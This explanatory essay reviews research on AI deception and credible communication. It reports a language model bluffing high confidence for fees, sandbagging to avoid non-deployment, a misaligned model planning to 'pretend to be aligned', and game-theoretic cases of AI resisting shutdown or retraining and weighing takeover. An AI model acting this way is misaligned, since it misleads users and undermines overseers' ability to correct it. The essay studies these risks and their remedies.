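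*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.5, or pay an AI agent a fee of 0.1 to try. The agent completes 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It observes whether the task is easy or hard, then reports high or low confidence. After the fee, delegating is worth 0.75 to the user on average if the task is easy and 0.05 if it is hard. Doing the task herself is worth 0.5, so she wants to delegate only the easy tasks.

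The agent's type consists of its ability and its honesty. An *able* agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. An *honest* agent always reports the truth, while a *strategic* one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees, which it collects even when it fails. The user and the agent interact twice. The user sees how well the agent does only if she delegates to it, so an agent that gets her to turn it down also keeps her from seeing it fail.

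In the second round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so it always claims high confidence. The user knows this, so she delegates after a high report only if she thinks at least 64% of such reports come from easy tasks. At 64%, the agent succeeds 60% of the time, and delegating is worth 0.5, the same as doing the task herself.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest and, independently, a 50% chance that it is able. If she also expects even strategic agents to tell the truth in the first round, she takes every high report to mean that the task is easy. If the agent then fails, she blames bad luck and thinks no worse of its honesty, because agents fail at 15% of easy tasks.

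A strategic agent with a hard task can exploit this by claiming high confidence. It then collects the fee and also looks more able, because able agents have easy tasks more often. The user's belief that it is able rises from 50% to 80%, so she hires it again and it collects a second fee. If it admits that the task is hard, it earns nothing in the first round, her belief falls to 20%, and she doesn't hire it for the second. Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round.

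Now suppose the user expects every strategic agent to claim high confidence. A failure then cuts her belief that the agent is honest from 50% to 13%, and she stops delegating. An admission of difficulty convinces her that the agent is honest, because she expects only honest agents to make one, so she will hire it next time. A strategic agent with a hard task can bluff and earn a fee now, with a 15% chance of succeeding and earning a second, or it can admit the difficulty and be sure of only the second fee. If it gives the first round a weight of δ and the second a weight of 1 − δ, bluffing is the better choice when δ > 0.85(1 − δ), which is when δ is above about 0.46.

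In this example, a more patient agent bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks. If strategic agents bluffed less often, an admission would mainly suggest low ability and lose the agent its next job, so bluffing would be the better choice. If they bluffed more often, an admission would be strong enough evidence of honesty to secure the next job, so admitting would be the better choice.

A strategic agent is less honest with a more trusting user. If the user starts out 90% sure that the agent is honest and 90% sure that it is able, a failure lowers her belief in its honesty only to 75%, and she keeps delegating. A strategic agent then does best to bluff on every hard task, however patient it is.

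An agent may also under-report by claiming that an easy task is hard. This benefits the agent only if the user responds to low reports at least as favorably as to high ones. Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber the honest ones. If 30% of agents are honest, the strategic ones would have to report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on at least 43% of hard ones. Under-reporting therefore occurs in equilibrium only when the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest, and it always comes with over-reporting.

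The agent in this model wants the work. A system that a developer is testing for dangerous capabilities may instead have a reason to look incompetent, whatever the developer believes about its honesty.

### What one model did

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the prompt, they told the model that it was "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY", that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its total weighted fees. They also gave it the true probability of success, 85% or 15%, so a false report could not come from the model misjudging its own chance of success. Before choosing a report, the model had to write down the fee it expected in each round after each possible report.

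The researchers used 25 combinations of the user's beliefs about honesty and ability, with each belief ranging from 10% to 90%, and four values of δ. They showed the model each kind of task 20 times in each of the resulting 100 situations and got 3,999 usable answers. They calculated what a rational user would do, so no user took part.

The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that the prompt said it would probably fail. It reported easy tasks correctly 98% of the time. The share of hard tasks on which it bluffed varied less than the theory predicts:

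| If the agent bluffs and fails | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 | Theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user still trusts it | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% | 100% throughout |
| The user stops trusting it | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% | 57% on average, then 100% at δ = 0.65 |
| The user never trusted it enough to delegate | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% | no prediction |

The close match in the second row is partly a coincidence. The predicted rates average 57% but range from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's own rates barely changed with those beliefs.

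The model's restraint seems to come from overly pessimistic estimates rather than from honesty. Where its estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. In cases where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance of this at 68% on average. Where its second fee was safe whatever happened, it expected only 44% of that fee. A model that predicted the user's behaviour more accurately would probably have bluffed more.

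In a second test, the researchers used real multiple-choice mathematics questions and did not tell the model its chance of success. They asked each question once plainly and once inside the game, and compared 1,088 pairs of answers:

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Extra confidence when right, compared with when wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
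| Correct answers when confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The model was already overconfident, and the game roughly doubled the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Its reports also became less useful, because its confidence differed less between right and wrong answers. Part of the wider gap came from an unexplained fall in accuracy.

### What the misreports cost the user

A user who believes a bluff loses 0.45, while she gains only 0.25 from a correctly delegated easy task. If half of all tasks are easy and she faces only strategic agents that misreport at the measured rates, she gains about 0.123 per task from easy tasks and loses 0.126 from bluffs by believing every report, so she would do slightly better without the agent.

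Knowing about the misreports hardly helps her, because she still can't tell from a high report whether a task is easy. Only 63.7% of high reports come from easy tasks, just below the 64.3% she needs, so she stops delegating altogether. She avoids being misled by the misreports, but she also loses the 0.125 per task that she would have gained with an honest agent.

Arghal and colleagues calculated these losses over both rounds and all their combinations of beliefs, including honest agents. A user who took reports at face value lost 68% of what she would have gained from delegating to agents that were always honest. Lost information accounted for 71% of this loss, and even a user who knew exactly how often agents misreport could not recover it. About 48% of the possible gains were therefore unrecoverable, and the user lost another 20% by taking reports at face value.

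These percentages are less reliable than the measured rates behind them. The researchers did not test the second round, which accounts for about two-thirds of the naive user's loss. They assumed that strategic agents would bluff on every hard task in that round, as the theory predicts. They also applied the able agent's bluffing rate to less able agents, although in a smaller test the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told it had low ability.

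A larger share of able agents reduces the harm, but even if all of them are able, a naive user who faces only strategic agents loses 36% of the possible gains. She does better without agents unless more than 64% are able. Too much suspicion can also hurt the user. Once more than 73% of the agents are able, a user who knows how agents misreport but underestimates how many are able turns away agents worth hiring, and so does worse than the naive user.

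The model also assumes that a user who delegates can always see whether the work is right. In practice, she may have to check it. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that delegation without adequate safeguards can suit each user while lowering standards for everyone.

### What a test in an assigned role can show

Because the prompt assigned gpt-oss-120b a strategic role and a goal, the experiment can't show how often the model would misreport without them. But once it had that goal, a fee for being believed was enough to make it misreport frequently, even though it had the correct information. A company could put such a goal into instructions that users never see. Training could also unintentionally have a similar effect. Arghal and colleagues cite studies in which training on human feedback made models more manipulative or more likely to flatter.

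The rate also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. The researchers tried several wordings on the same grid. Under the five that defined the user clearly enough to give meaningful results, the model bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks. The headline figure of 56% is the lowest of these results and describes one model under one prompt, so it is not a general rate of dishonesty.

*Nudgeability* (2026) found that wording also strongly affects whether models answer a question or hand it over. In 18 experiments on models that anyone can download, replacing expressions of confidence with expressions of doubt changed how often the models delegated by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Whether a model changed its decision on a question had little to do with how well it could answer it. The experiments did not measure misreporting, but they suggest that a model's apparent confidence can be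 a poor guide to its competence even when no fee is involved.

Some AI systems have misled people when deception served their objectives. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes two examples. Cicero, which Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, persuaded human players to form alliances with it and then broke them. A version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately made misaligned wrote during a test that it would "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed every evaluation. Cicero's objective was to win the game, and Claude's was a goal Anthropic had given it. These examples show what models can do when they have such objectives, but they are much weaker evidence about how often models acquire them by accident.

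### Rewarding the confession separately

If misreports come from a reward for being believed, one remedy is to reward the report only for its honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI has tried this. After answering a request, the model writes a second output, called a *confession*, in which it lists what a good answer should have done, reports whether its answer complied, and notes any doubts. A separate AI model judges the confession and rewards it only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps its reward for the task even if it confesses, so the scheme is more generous than the leniency programmes described earlier, which still imposed some penalty on violators.

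Barak and colleagues expect this to work because honesty is usually easier than an elaborate lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution, so faking it earns more reward. In the confession, the model could lie again, with a 50% chance of success. But if it admits that it cheated, it can show exactly how, and the judge will probably accept that evidence more than half the time. Honest confession therefore earns more reward as long as the judge accepts true confessions more often than false ones, even if the judge is easy to fool.

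They tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge also scored the confessions, but they became more accurate and eventually identified nearly all the failures.

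A later training run gave mixed results on tests unlike those used in training. The model became more likely to state, when it had misbehaved, that the misbehaviour had made it fail a requirement. Results worsened on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability, in which the model was warned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The model often admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues judged most of these cases borderline. Still, a judge could easily confirm that the answers were wrong, but would find it much harder to verify the motive the model left out.

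Confessions also miss honest mistakes more often than deliberate misbehaviour, because a confused model can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. They cover only what the developer thought to ask about. OpenAI tested whether confessions help a second model monitor the first. The monitor often did worse with a confession than with the first model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, though confessions sometimes helped. Confessions come after the misbehaviour, so they can reveal it but don't prevent it.

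The larger uncertainty is how a model would behave if it cared about the consequences of confessing. Suppose the judge accepts a true admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time, and each acceptance earns a reward of 1. Honesty then earns 0.4 more on average. But if the model expected its developer to retire it after a confession, and valued staying in use at more than 0.4, it would do better by denying. The same difficulty arose with the analyst whose forecasts brought the team a larger budget. Developers want confessions so that they can act on them, so they can't easily promise that a confession will have no consequences.

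### Humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma

A developer could instead offer a misaligned system something in return for admitting what it wants, but the system would have to believe the offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law would give it little reason to do so. They are concerned with future systems that can plan, are roughly as capable as people, and have goals that partly differ from their owners'. The law treats such a system as property. Its owner gains by replacing it with one that shares more of the owner's goals. The system can expect this, and it gains by resisting.

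In their model, humans and AI systems each choose whether to attack the other or ignore it. Attacking means permanently disempowering the other side. Attacks by humans include shutting an AI system down or retraining it.

| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans ignore | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. The result assumes that destroying a peaceful opponent is worth more than living alongside it. If damage reduced the payoff from such an attack from 5,000 to below 3,000, the game would be a stag hunt, and each side would attack only out of fear.

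Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Courts could then enforce many small exchanges, such as computing power for medical research, and both sides would lose the gains from future exchanges if they fought. A contract never to attack would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Salib and Goldstein also reject two apparently simple remedies. Threatening AI systems with punishment adds little when they already expect to be shut down. Giving them a right not to be shut down isn't credible, because humans can't commit to respecting it as the systems become more capable, and it would benefit the systems only at humans' expense.

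Suppose peace lets each side gain a further T from trade. Peace then pays 3,000 + T, which beats attacking a peaceful opponent if T is above 2,000. Attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so the game becomes a stag hunt. If p is the probability that the other side stays peaceful, peace is the better choice when

p ≥ 1,000/(T − 1,000).

If T is 3,000, each side must think the other is at least 50% likely to stay peaceful. The threshold falls to 20% if T is 6,000. Trade therefore removes the temptation to attack but not the fear of being attacked, which credible communication can reduce.

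One objection is that an AI system would break its side of a bargain once it could. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, considers a young AI that people could still shut down and that promises them a share of the future if they let it grow. It argues that such a system probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. This is Powell's commitment problem, in which the side gaining strength can't commit its later self to the bargain. Salib and Goldstein's answer applies only to moderately powerful systems, for which conflict is risky and trade with people is still valuable.

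*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that even a far more capable system would have reason to respect an agreement that gave it legal rights, because the agreement would also protect it from other AI systems. This reason applies only if several systems are strong enough to threaten one another. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first such system will have no serious rivals, and that its copies, if they share its goals and can coordinate, will in effect act as one system.

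Others worry that legal rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already resolve conflicts between people's rights, and could use fair procedures to resolve conflicts between people and AI systems too. This would keep an off-switch lawful, but each exception would make the rights less valuable to the system. A system would trust its rights only if it expected courts to interpret the exception narrowly.

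### Whether an AI system could believe a promise

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden starts with the problem the AI system faces. The system cannot tell a genuine offer from a test, because its developer controls what it sees and remembers and routinely tests it with invented scenarios.

Suppose that a system would lose 10 by revealing that it is misaligned, and that its developer offers compensation worth 30. If the system thinks the offer is genuine with probability q, accepting is worth 30q − 10, so it should accept only if q is at least 1/3. If the developer has run nine fake offers for every genuine one, q is 10%, and the system should refuse unless the promised compensation is worth at least 100. Each fake offer may teach researchers something, but it also raises the compensation that a genuine offer must promise.

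Finnveden proposes three policies, which a developer could adopt together:

- *No deception about deals.* The developer lists the situations where it may want to bargain, such as paying a system to reveal its goals or to show its full abilities. It then never lies in those situations and never fakes them.
- *An honesty string.* The developer announces a particular sequence of characters and never lies to a system when that sequence is present. It removes the sequence from other people's messages so that they can't misuse it.
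- *Compensation.* If a system helps the developer at its own expense, especially because someone deceived it, the developer tries to make up the loss later. It saves the system and its records so that investigators can eventually work out what it is owed.

These policies leave the developer free to hide its security measures and to test whether a system would seize power if it had the chance, but they restrict research into how systems behave in realistic negotiations. Developers may also want some models to resist every kind of lie, including false offers, and would have to warn those models to expect them. Finnveden concludes that a developer may have to choose, for each model, between testing it against every lie and being able to bargain with it.

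Announcing a policy is not enough to convince an AI system, since a dishonest developer would announce the same one. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, which builds on the proposal, acknowledges that the policy works only if the system believes the developer has really adopted it. Finnveden suggests making the commitment in public and early. Future systems' training data would then include years of discussion about it, which would be hard to fake convincingly. This might convince a system that the developer made the commitment, but the system would still have to judge whether the developer will keep it.

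Reputation may be too weak for that when the stakes are high. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Being honest with AIs* points out that people don't lend a million dollars on good faith alone and at some point want "a contract with real bite to it". Salib and Goldstein note that contracts between people and AI systems are at best unenforceable under current law. Finnveden also accepts that a company couldn't repay a system that gave up an 80% chance of taking over the world, and that a promise of later payment wouldn't motivate a system that cares only about the coming year.

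Developers' early record of dealing honestly with AI systems is mixed. Redwood Research's post criticises one experiment in Anthropic's work on deliberately misaligned models because it resembled a genuine negotiation, but nobody followed through when the model confessed. In a later experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal whether it was misaligned, and the researchers kept their main commitments. The prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained the model, but Anthropic's model welfare lead explained the full situation when Claude asked for more information.
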